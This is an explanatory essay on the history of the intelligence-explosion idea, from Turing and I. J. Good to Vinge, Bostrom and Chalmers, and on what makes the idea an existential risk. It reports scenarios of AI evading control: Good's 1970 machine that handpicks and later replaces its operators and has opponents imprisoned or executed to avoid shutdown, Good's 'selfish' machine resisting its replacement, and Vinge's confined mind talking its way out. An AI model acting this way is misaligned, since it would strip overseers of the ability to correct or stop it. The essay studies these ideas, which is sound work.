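# The intelligence explosion and how it came to be seen as an existential risk

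## What do "intelligence explosion" and "existential risk" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, in which machines design better machines, which in turn design still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase and hoped the event would come soon. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opened with the claim that "the survival of man" depended on building such a machine early. By the early 2010s, a small group of philosophers and researchers was describing the same event as a possible end of humanity. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) credited the idea to Good and warned that an explosion could cause human extinction. Two years later, a new research centre at Cambridge put superintelligent AI among the four greatest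 threats to humanity, according to *The Singularity* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

The contrast is less sharp than that, because Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already allowed that an "explosion" might bring either utopia or extermination. But the later writers could also classify the danger as an existential risk, a category the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced only in 2002. How far they disagreed with Good depends on what "intelligence explosion" and "existential risk" cover.

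### A machine that builds a better machine

Suppose an AI system is about as good at AI research as the engineers who built it, and it designs a second system that is slightly better at AI research. The second system then designs a third. Because the second system is a better designer than the first, the third may be a bigger improvement or may arrive sooner. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement.

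The "self" in "self-improvement" is used loosely. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term both to a system that rewrites its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system. He also includes loops in which humans still do almost all the work, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a narrower definition from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which self-improvement must raise the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. By this definition, a chess program that trains itself to play better chess does not qualify, since playing better chess does not make it better at designing chess programs.

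On either meaning, recursive self-improvement is a mechanism that might produce an explosion. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that even if a few generations of systems show gains in the ability to improve, sustained acceleration need not follow. Whether it does depends largely on the returns to research, meaning how much AI improves for each added unit of research effort, and on the generation time, meaning how long it takes to get from one system to its improved successor.

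The time between generations depends heavily on what the machines are improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that runs on better software alone from one that also needs better chip designs, and from a "full-stack" explosion that needs better chip production as well. Training a new model is the quickest of these steps, and building a chip factory is the slowest. AI already does some of the software work. Ord mentions an AI-designed method for multiplying matrices, a basic operation in neural networks, and AI-written code for new AI systems. AI is therefore already helping to improve AI, with people still involved, but whether this will lead to runaway improvement is an open question.

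In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave the researchers they interviewed a working definition of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI develops a more advanced one, faster and better than the last time, so that capabilities grow exponentially and the process eventually needs no human intervention. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that "effective compute", which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, already grows about tenfold a year. That growth is already exponential, and people have driven most of it, so an explosion would have to show up as a sharp rise in the growth rate itself.

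Writers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) requires only that each step beyond human level follow the last "within decades", so his argument is compatible with a takeoff that lasts decades.

Definitions of superintelligence vary just as much. Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. The usual word is now superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, but writers differ on how large the difference must be. Chalmers asks for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues start from artificial general intelligence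 (AGI), which they define as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They compare superintelligence with organisations instead of individuals. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. A machine could meet Good's definition by far surpassing every individual and still fall short of Genewein and colleagues' standard, so two people who disagree about how soon superintelligence would follow AGI may be assuming different gaps between the two.

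### Three meanings of "singularity"

Many people call all of this "the singularity". The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" to mean much the same thing. Yudkowsky had complained about this habit years earlier, in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the 2010 warning under an earlier name. His essay distinguishes three ideas.

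One is accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. New technology helps produce more technology, so the pace of change keeps rising, even without machines that design machines. An example in an Alignment Forum entry on the term is the claim that the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 before them. The strong form of the idea is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive.

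The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had a different idea, that of a horizon past which prediction fails. His 1993 article *The Coming Technological Singularity* treats the creation of superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. The reasoning is that a person would have to be at least as intelligent as such a mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, saying that anyone who could predict its next move would have to play at its level.

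The third idea is Good's intelligence explosion, which Chalmers takes as the core sense of "singularity". The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computing speed to 2099 assumes that the trend will continue after smarter-than-human designers arrive, which the strong explosion thesis denies. They also assume that people can forecast the world beyond that point, which the strong horizon thesis denies.

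The horizon idea also conflicts with any argument about danger. If nobody can predict anything about what a superintelligence would do, nobody can say that it would probably harm people, or that it would save them. The case for existential risk therefore needs some predictability. Yudkowsky and colleagues find it in a system's aims rather than its actions. An engineer who inspects Deep Blue cannot prove that it will beat the world champion, but can see that it searches for winning positions.

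In mathematics, a singularity is more strictly a point where a modelled quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Chalmers shows how one could arise. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the designers experience time, and the designers are themselves computer programs. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit inside four years. This is physically impossible, as Chalmers goes on to say, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The model may still describe part of the growth. But it describes an explosion of speed, which Chalmers treats as logically independent of intelligence, since a mediocre designer could work a thousand times faster without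 becoming any better at design.

### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Permanence distinguishes it from a global catastrophic risk, which is a risk of very great harm worldwide from which humanity might recover. A world war with conventional weapons could kill tens of millions of people, but Bostrom does not count it as an existential risk because humanity could eventually rebuild.

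Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but the definition covers others. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as recoverable, while the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example of an existential catastrophe. The permanent regime need not be crueler or kill more people in any given year; it counts as existential because it never ends. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) lists three kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a permanently flawed way, or reaches it with good prospects and then permanently ruins them.

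To explain why existential risks are distinct from lesser catastrophes that could still kill billions, Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the largest difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a larger difference between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on it at any one time, at least 10 quadrillion future lives are at stake. He openly assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. Readers who give little weight to people not yet born will see a smaller gap between catastrophic and existential risks.

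The clause about lost potential matters for superintelligence because a machine that killed every human would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. The first half of the definition, read literally, would not apply to it. Bostrom still counts this case as extinction, but in his terms it is a catastrophe because a future worth having is lost. The clause also covers a world where people live comfortably under machines whose goals they can never again change, provided the loss of potential is drastic enough.

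It remains an open question how large a loss must be to count as drastic, and how lasting it must be to count as permanent. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion not completely clear and compares definitions based on lost potential with definitions based on lost expected value. The two can disagree about a case such as a world dictatorship with a 2% chance of ever falling. Humanity's potential is arguably intact, since a good future is still possible, but nearly all of its expected value is gone. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded, suggested that it is sometimes better just to say "extinction risk", which everyone understands. However, that term doesn't cover a permanent dictatorship.

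Bostrom also uses "risk" in a technical sense that depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk. Calling an intelligence explosion an existential risk therefore means that present knowledge does not rule out a terminal outcome, which is a much weaker claim than that the outcome is likely.

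### From an explosion to a catastrophe

Several separate claims lie between machines that design machines and the loss of humanity's future. The whole argument runs as follows:

1. Machines can reach human level at intellectual work.
2. They would then improve themselves, or build improved successors.
3. The improvement would be large and fast.
4. The resulting superintelligence could have goals that conflict with human goals.
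5. People could not correct the mistake afterwards.

An intelligence explosion needs only the first three. Chalmers's formal argument stops there and concludes that superintelligence will exist unless something prevents it. He names a cure for all known diseases and an end to the human race among the possible consequences, and his premises give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

A reader can reject the argument at any step. Someone may accept that machines could improve themselves but doubt that they would, because a disaster might intervene or people might forbid it. Someone else may accept self-improvement but expect each advance to take more effort than the last, so that progress becomes very slow.

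The claim about goals usually rests on two further ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, and could come into conflict with people over them. Some moral philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis. The 2012 blog post *The Singularity* explains their position that greater intelligence brings more accurate moral beliefs, and that those beliefs motivate whoever holds them. On that view, a superintelligence would probably be good, and people should hurry to build it.

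A machine with hostile goals might still lack the power to act on them. Proposals to confine a superintelligence, or to let it only answer questions, assume that it can be intelligent without being powerful. The opposing worry is that a machine that improves quickly enough would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, before anyone noticed that its goals were hostile.

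The blog post argues for doom from strong premises: the creation of a superhuman AI is inevitable, and the AI is "highly likely" to be unfriendly. A forecast of catastrophe would need premises about that strong, whereas a claim of risk needs only premises about what could happen. Weaker premises support a weaker conclusion, and the uncertainty compounds with each claim. For illustration, suppose someone gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is then about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. Two people can therefore differ modestly on every claim and end up a factor of ten apart on the conclusion. Both would still be describing an existential risk, since Bostrom's definition sets no minimum probability.

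AI could be dangerous even if the chain does not hold. The blog post points out that machines somewhat more intelligent than people could bring many of the same harms without an explosion, perhaps in milder form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates AI systems that pursue the wrong goals on their own from harmful human use, organisational failure and reckless competition, which have different causes and may need different safeguards. Those last three risks would remain even if an intelligence explosion were impossible.

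## Where did the idea come from, and what did I. J. Good argue?

Going by his own references, Good had touched on an intelligence explosion at least three times before the 1965 paper. Alan Turing and John von Neumann, two founders of computer science, had come close to the idea before him. Good knew Turing well. During the Second World War they broke German ciphers together at Bletchley Park, where they also discussed intelligent machines and played chess, according to James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

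The fear that machines will replace people is much older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an online timeline of early ideas about the danger, begins in 1863 with the English novelist Samuel Butler, who argued that people were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine. Butler's machines improve because people keep improving them, and he did not have the idea of a machine that could do this work itself.

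### Chain reactions in minds and machines

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation. Near the end of the paper, he returned to an objection from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century about Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer. Lovelace held that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Turing allowed that one could picture a machine as responding to an idea someone puts in and then going quiet, like a piano string after the hammer strikes it.

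Turing then compared minds to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were first called. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a pile above the critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, a single idea can grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

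If each idea prompts *r* further ideas on average, one idea leads to an expected total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … ideas, so a small difference in *r* can decide whether the process dies out or keeps growing. When *r* is 0.9, the expected total is 10 and the process dies out. When *r* is 1.1, the expected total has no limit, and the twentieth round alone brings an average of nearly seven new ideas.

In Turing's comparison, though, ideas multiply inside a single mind, and no machine builds another machine. Turing did not present the passage as a convincing argument, and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief". He came nearer to machine improvement when he suggested building a simple "child machine", educating it, and trying another design if it learned badly, though a human experimenter would still do the redesigning. He expected this to work faster than evolution, since an experimenter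 who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, described a machine that learns from a schoolmaster and, late in its education, investigates its own rules for making choices. He said such machines would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

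Turing did not say whether this would be a disaster, and he proposed nothing to prevent it. He expected opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. The talk describes a machine takeover but not an intelligence explosion, since Turing's machines get ahead through learning and conversation, and he never mentions that they might design better machines.

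Von Neumann, who was working on a general theory of automata that build other automata, had the other half of the idea. In a 1948 paper that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he observed that simple automata can build only automata less complicated than themselves, so complexity decreases with each generation. Above a certain minimum level of complexity, an automaton can reproduce itself or even build something more complex. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he called this level a "critical size" and said that above it, the building of automata by automata can become "explosive" if people arrange it properly.

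According to the timeline, von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. That seems fair, but he was describing complexity, not intelligence. He also didn't mention speed in the passage. Living things fit his description, since some have had more complex descendants, but this took billions of years of evolution.

Von Neumann also seems to have been the first to use the word "singularity" in this connection. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by Vinge, quotes a memorial article in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and Vinge reads von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary technical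 progress. If so, von Neumann spoke of explosive automata and of a singularity without connecting them.

### Good's earlier versions

Good's first contribution was a remark in a review of a book on calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree (Good, 1951, *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*). Hartree had left open whether future machines would think for themselves. Good suggested that a machine would probably cross the threshold from intellectual inferior to intellectual superior when it could do its own programming, and that it might then become "a modern oracle". He later cited this review as a source for the idea of an intelligence explosion, although it describes only the threshold and not a loop of self-improvement.

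Good described the loop in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which IBM printed the following June. (Barrat dates IBM's interest in Good to 1960 and the idea to 1962, but both dates are too late.) Most of the lecture is about perceptrons, the simple artificial neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing. Near the end, Good imagines a machine that costs perhaps $100 million and can design a better one. He says that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

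In this lecture, Good allowed for either utopia or extermination. He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and concluded that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He did not explain how to do that.

In the lecture, Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was near a "critical size", a term von Neumann had used, so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

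Good set out the steps in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, which he edited with two colleagues. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million or so were spent in human form, so he assumed that most of the work came before the human stage. Engineers could probably get from the lizard to a baby at many times the expense, and then to "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one.

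The result would be an "explosive development in science", which a note defines as development far faster than any science has ever seen. A tenfold speed-up of medical research might meet this modest definition. Good expected medicine to make major advances every month. He also expected overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because the robots they designed would be so efficient. The machines would have to give good political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence caused.

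Good saw that a machine's motives might interrupt the loop, because a "selfish" machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, which would remove its reason to refuse. But this would also give more power to a machine that had just put its own interests first, which Good does not discuss.

Good wanted only one such machine in the end, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed the two machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this "a possible route to world government" and added the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!" The tone is playful, and he gives no reason why machines built by rival powers would merge.

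Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, people would have to make do with machines that were very useful for retrieving information, and that could translate languages and write poetry quickly but without much inspiration. The main hope for explosive progress would then lie in specially bred human geniuses, who might find a way past the ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but he suggested there could be one because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a company or a country can be too large. An editor of the book added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the point applies equally to AI research.

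### The 1965 paper

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, which he hoped would help engineers build the machine. The intelligence explosion takes up only a few paragraphs.

Good opens by saying that human survival depends on the machine, then turns immediately to the brain. When he later discusses the machine's value, he says it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. It might solve the social problems it created, as well as those "created by microbes and men". He does not say which dangers he has in mind. Barrat suggests the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and a note Good wrote much later connects the opening sentence with the Cold War. Even so, Good's discussion of the machine's value supports only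 the claim that it would help humanity survive, which is much weaker than the claim that survival depends on it.

By definition, an ultraintelligent machine outdoes people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Whether the last step follows from the others is a separate question, but the definition makes this argument different from the 1958 version. The machine in that version only had to be good enough to design a better one, while this one already outdoes every human designer before the explosion starts. That makes the first improvement easier to believe in, but the argument now explains less about how people would build the first machine.

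Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that writers almost always leave this condition out. One online collection of quotations from Good, for example, ends the sentence at "need ever make". Vinge did quote the condition in 1993, but Good himself omits it when he repeats the claim in his conclusions.

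The condition is also strange because Good expects the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than expecting them to work this out before they build it. If people don't yet know how to control the machine, they have no independent reason to trust its instructions, and a hostile machine could give them instructions that don't work. The condition makes sense if a machine can be docile at first for some other reason, such as the way its builders trained it, and can then help them make that docility last. Good describes how such a machine might learn through rewards and punishments, like a child, but he never connects this training with the problem of control.

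Good also replied to an objection from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

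Good's reply depends on the figure of double the cost, which he does not derive. He had been even more optimistic in the 1962 chapter, where he put only "a further small percentage increase in cost" between an ordinary baby and Newton. If going from human level to far beyond it cost a thousand times as much, Bowden's objection would still largely hold, at least until machines became cheaper.

Good's estimate of the machine's value is partly a joke. The economist C. F. Carter had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at at least £100,000 million. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", about £100 million, to build it, but he thought that sum worth spending even on a tiny chance of success. But he noted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's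 value might be negative. He also wrote that humanity might become "redundant". He asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it when it became obsolete, and he expected people to fear and respect such machines and "perhaps even" love them.

Some of Good's engineering proposals have held up better than others. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly from rewards and punishments, and to be good at ordinary language. Today's leading AI systems match that description fairly well. He also thought the artificial neurons might communicate through tiny radio transmitters, which have turned out to be unnecessary.

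### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good's later writing focuses more on the dangers. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with them. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He argued that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon justified an early start, because its effects would be enormous, whether good or bad.

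In the same article, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good responded to the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. At the start of this story, the machine's only power is to give advice that people follow. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

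By 1970 he had also considered a world in which people had become redundant and then extinct. If machines could not be conscious, their complex society might carry on with nobody there to take an interest in it. Good gave this "zombie" world a value of zero, but he preferred it to many past human societies, whose value he thought was negative because most people had lived in misery.

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good, then 82, its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but his longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, kept a copy and gave it to Barrat after Good's death. In it, Good recalls the sentence about survival, which he wrote during the Cold War, and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent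 the machines from taking over, and wrote that "we are lemmings."

Barrat calls this a U-turn. It reverses the 1965 sentence, but Good had already described the possibility of extermination forty years before the note, and he had now changed his mind about which outcome to expect. The note is only a few sentences long and contains no new argument that a takeover would kill people. Its explanation differs from the 1962 chapter, where the American and Russian machines make peace and merge. By 1998, Good thought that rivalry between countries would prevent anyone from stopping.

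### Competition, and the case for going ahead

Others had made the point about rivalry long before, including Cade, whose 1966 argument the timeline quotes. Cade argued that only a major national effort could build a superhuman machine, and that a country that paid for one would want to use it to decide national policy. Its leaders would get worse decisions if they restricted the machine's information, but would in effect hand the country over to it if they didn't. Any country that refused to hand over control would fall behind, so it would have to choose between surrendering to its own machine and being dominated by countries that already had. Cade expected this to end in a dictatorship over the whole Earth. Good had hoped for a single machine, under the United Nations, because it would prevent conflict.

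In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz treated Good's opening sentence as an open question. He wrote that human survival might depend on an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant, and he doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could predict which. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described the self-improvement loop with a set of growth equations in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*.

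The roboticist Hans Moravec came closest to supplying the argument that Good's opening sentence lacked. In a 1988 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, Moravec says that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", because even machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. He still thought that people had very little choice about building them, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would arrive, and a larger and more capable culture would be better able to deal with it. If that culture grew fast enough, he thought, it would have some chance of surviving forever.

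Moravec therefore saw the danger and still recommended going ahead. He showed that building the machines could reduce some risks, but not that this reduction is larger than the risk from the machines themselves. Several of the disasters he mentioned, such as the expansion of the Sun, are also too remote to be a reason to hurry. He wanted to keep "our culture" viable, but that culture might outlive the people who now belong to it.

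### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He accepted Good's loop and said that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway", but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is a reasonable criticism of the 1965 paper, which treats the machine mainly as an invention for people to use. It is less fair to Good's work as a whole, since by 1970 he had described a machine that manipulates its operators and has its opponents executed.

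Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought improving people would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, and suggested projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers.

He named "the physical extinction of the human race" as one possible outcome and added that it might not be the scariest. The new minds might relate to people as people now relate to animals. Minds of roughly human ability might survive as components in larger systems, and some of these minds might be so devoted to one task that we would think them mentally ill.

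Vinge did not expect precautions to work. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed restricting superhuman machines with physical barriers or strict rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to freedom. Good's machine escapes the off switch in much the same way. Vinge also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions.

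For the same reason, Vinge thought that no government could stop the development. He argued that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so great that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He stated this as a general principle and did not discuss whether countries could agree on a ban and verify that others complied.

Vernor Vinge, though worried, described himself as a technological optimist and imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" if people managed to build superhuman servants that stayed safe. He thought people still had some freedom to set the starting conditions, though it might be hard to know which choices would help. He also took seriously the chance that the singularity would never happen. If single neurons did far more computation than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might fall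 short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. He expected that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

### The dates that passed

Most of these writers gave dates, and the early ones were wrong.

| Source | Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A computer that fools an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | No program managed it by then |
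| Good, 1958 lecture | A "really useful" artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1988) | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that set off explosive progress | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Missed |
| *The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |

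The forecasts differ in what they predict. Turing's test requires only a good imitation of a person, which is much less than ultraintelligence. Good was also more cautious in 1965 than in 1962, and a single miss cannot refute a forecast that something is more likely than not.

Good relied heavily on comparing hardware with the brain. He counted neurons and connections, and compared them with electronic parts that would work about a million times as fast. In 1965 he wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, a speed that commercial processors reached around 2000. But faster parts alone would not have been enough to meet his deadline, because nobody knew how to program or train a machine to use them intelligently. Turing had recognised in 1950 that the problem was mainly programming, but his own predicted date was also too early.

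Vinge knew about this record and cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid the same charge, he gave definite dates. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, but said he would be surprised only if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based his estimate on trends in hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years.

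Good's argument is about what would happen after someone builds the first machine, so the missed dates for building it do not refute the loop. They do show that Good badly underestimated how hard it would be to build that machine, even though he was confident about the explosion that would follow.

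## Does Good's conclusion follow from his premises?

Good's 1965 argument for an explosion reads like a simple deduction. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines even better than itself.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

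The first two steps show only that the machine could design better machines than people can, not that it could design one better than itself. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers fills this gap by arguing that if people designed the first machine, then a machine better than any that people can design must also be better than the first one. This works as long as some better machine is possible.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is much less secure. A machine that could design a better one might never do so. Even if every machine does, the improvements might not add up to much. If the first ultraintelligent machine scores 1 and its successors score 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with each gain half as large as the last, the machines keep improving forever but never reach 2. If the scores double instead, they go 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Good's premises are equally true in both cases, but the tenth successor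 scores about 1.999 in the first and 1,024 in the second.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh has made the same point. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) quotes him as saying that an AI might improve itself "an infinite number of times" although the overall change in its intelligence "could be bounded". Good also says that the explosion would leave human intelligence far behind, but by his definition the first ultraintelligent machine would already have done so.

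### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected the conclusion to have to say which step was wrong, so he divided the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will be superintelligence.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three are conditional on no "defeater" intervening, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or a lack of interest. A lack of ability is not a defeater, so if the machines' gains shrink towards nothing, the third premise is false.

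Good assumed that the machine already existed, so he did not need the first premise. Chalmers gave two arguments for it. First, the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it much faster. In one of 26 responses to Chalmers published by the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in the appeal to evolution. Intelligence may have evolved on Earth through extraordinary luck. Observers can exist only where intelligence has evolved, so our own existence does not show that its evolution was easy. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers relied mainly on brain simulation instead.

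The second premise holds only if people build the first human-level AI by a method that they can easily improve, and whose improvement yields more intelligent systems. Having babies produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain more accurately has the same drawback, since even a perfect simulation would only copy an ordinary mind. Chalmers expects machine learning to do better, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

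Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, asks why anyone should expect that. Like Yudkowsky, he separates being good at a task from being able to improve one's ability at it. He noted that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that this had not improved deep learning itself, which people had refined with their own intelligence. His example is now out of date. Ord cites AI systems that find better algorithms for training neural networks and that run experiments to improve other AI systems. But Walsh's distinction still matters, because the third premise holds only if the two abilities rise together.

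Chalmers argues for the third premise by mathematical induction. If every machine can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed ratio, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. It need not go on forever to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation gains 10%, the series reaches it in 49 generations.

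Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis to keep the ratio from shrinking. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The doubling series fits this thesis, and the series that never reaches 2 violates it. Chalmers gives an example similar to the second series, in which a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. If that pattern continued, no machine would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who started the process.

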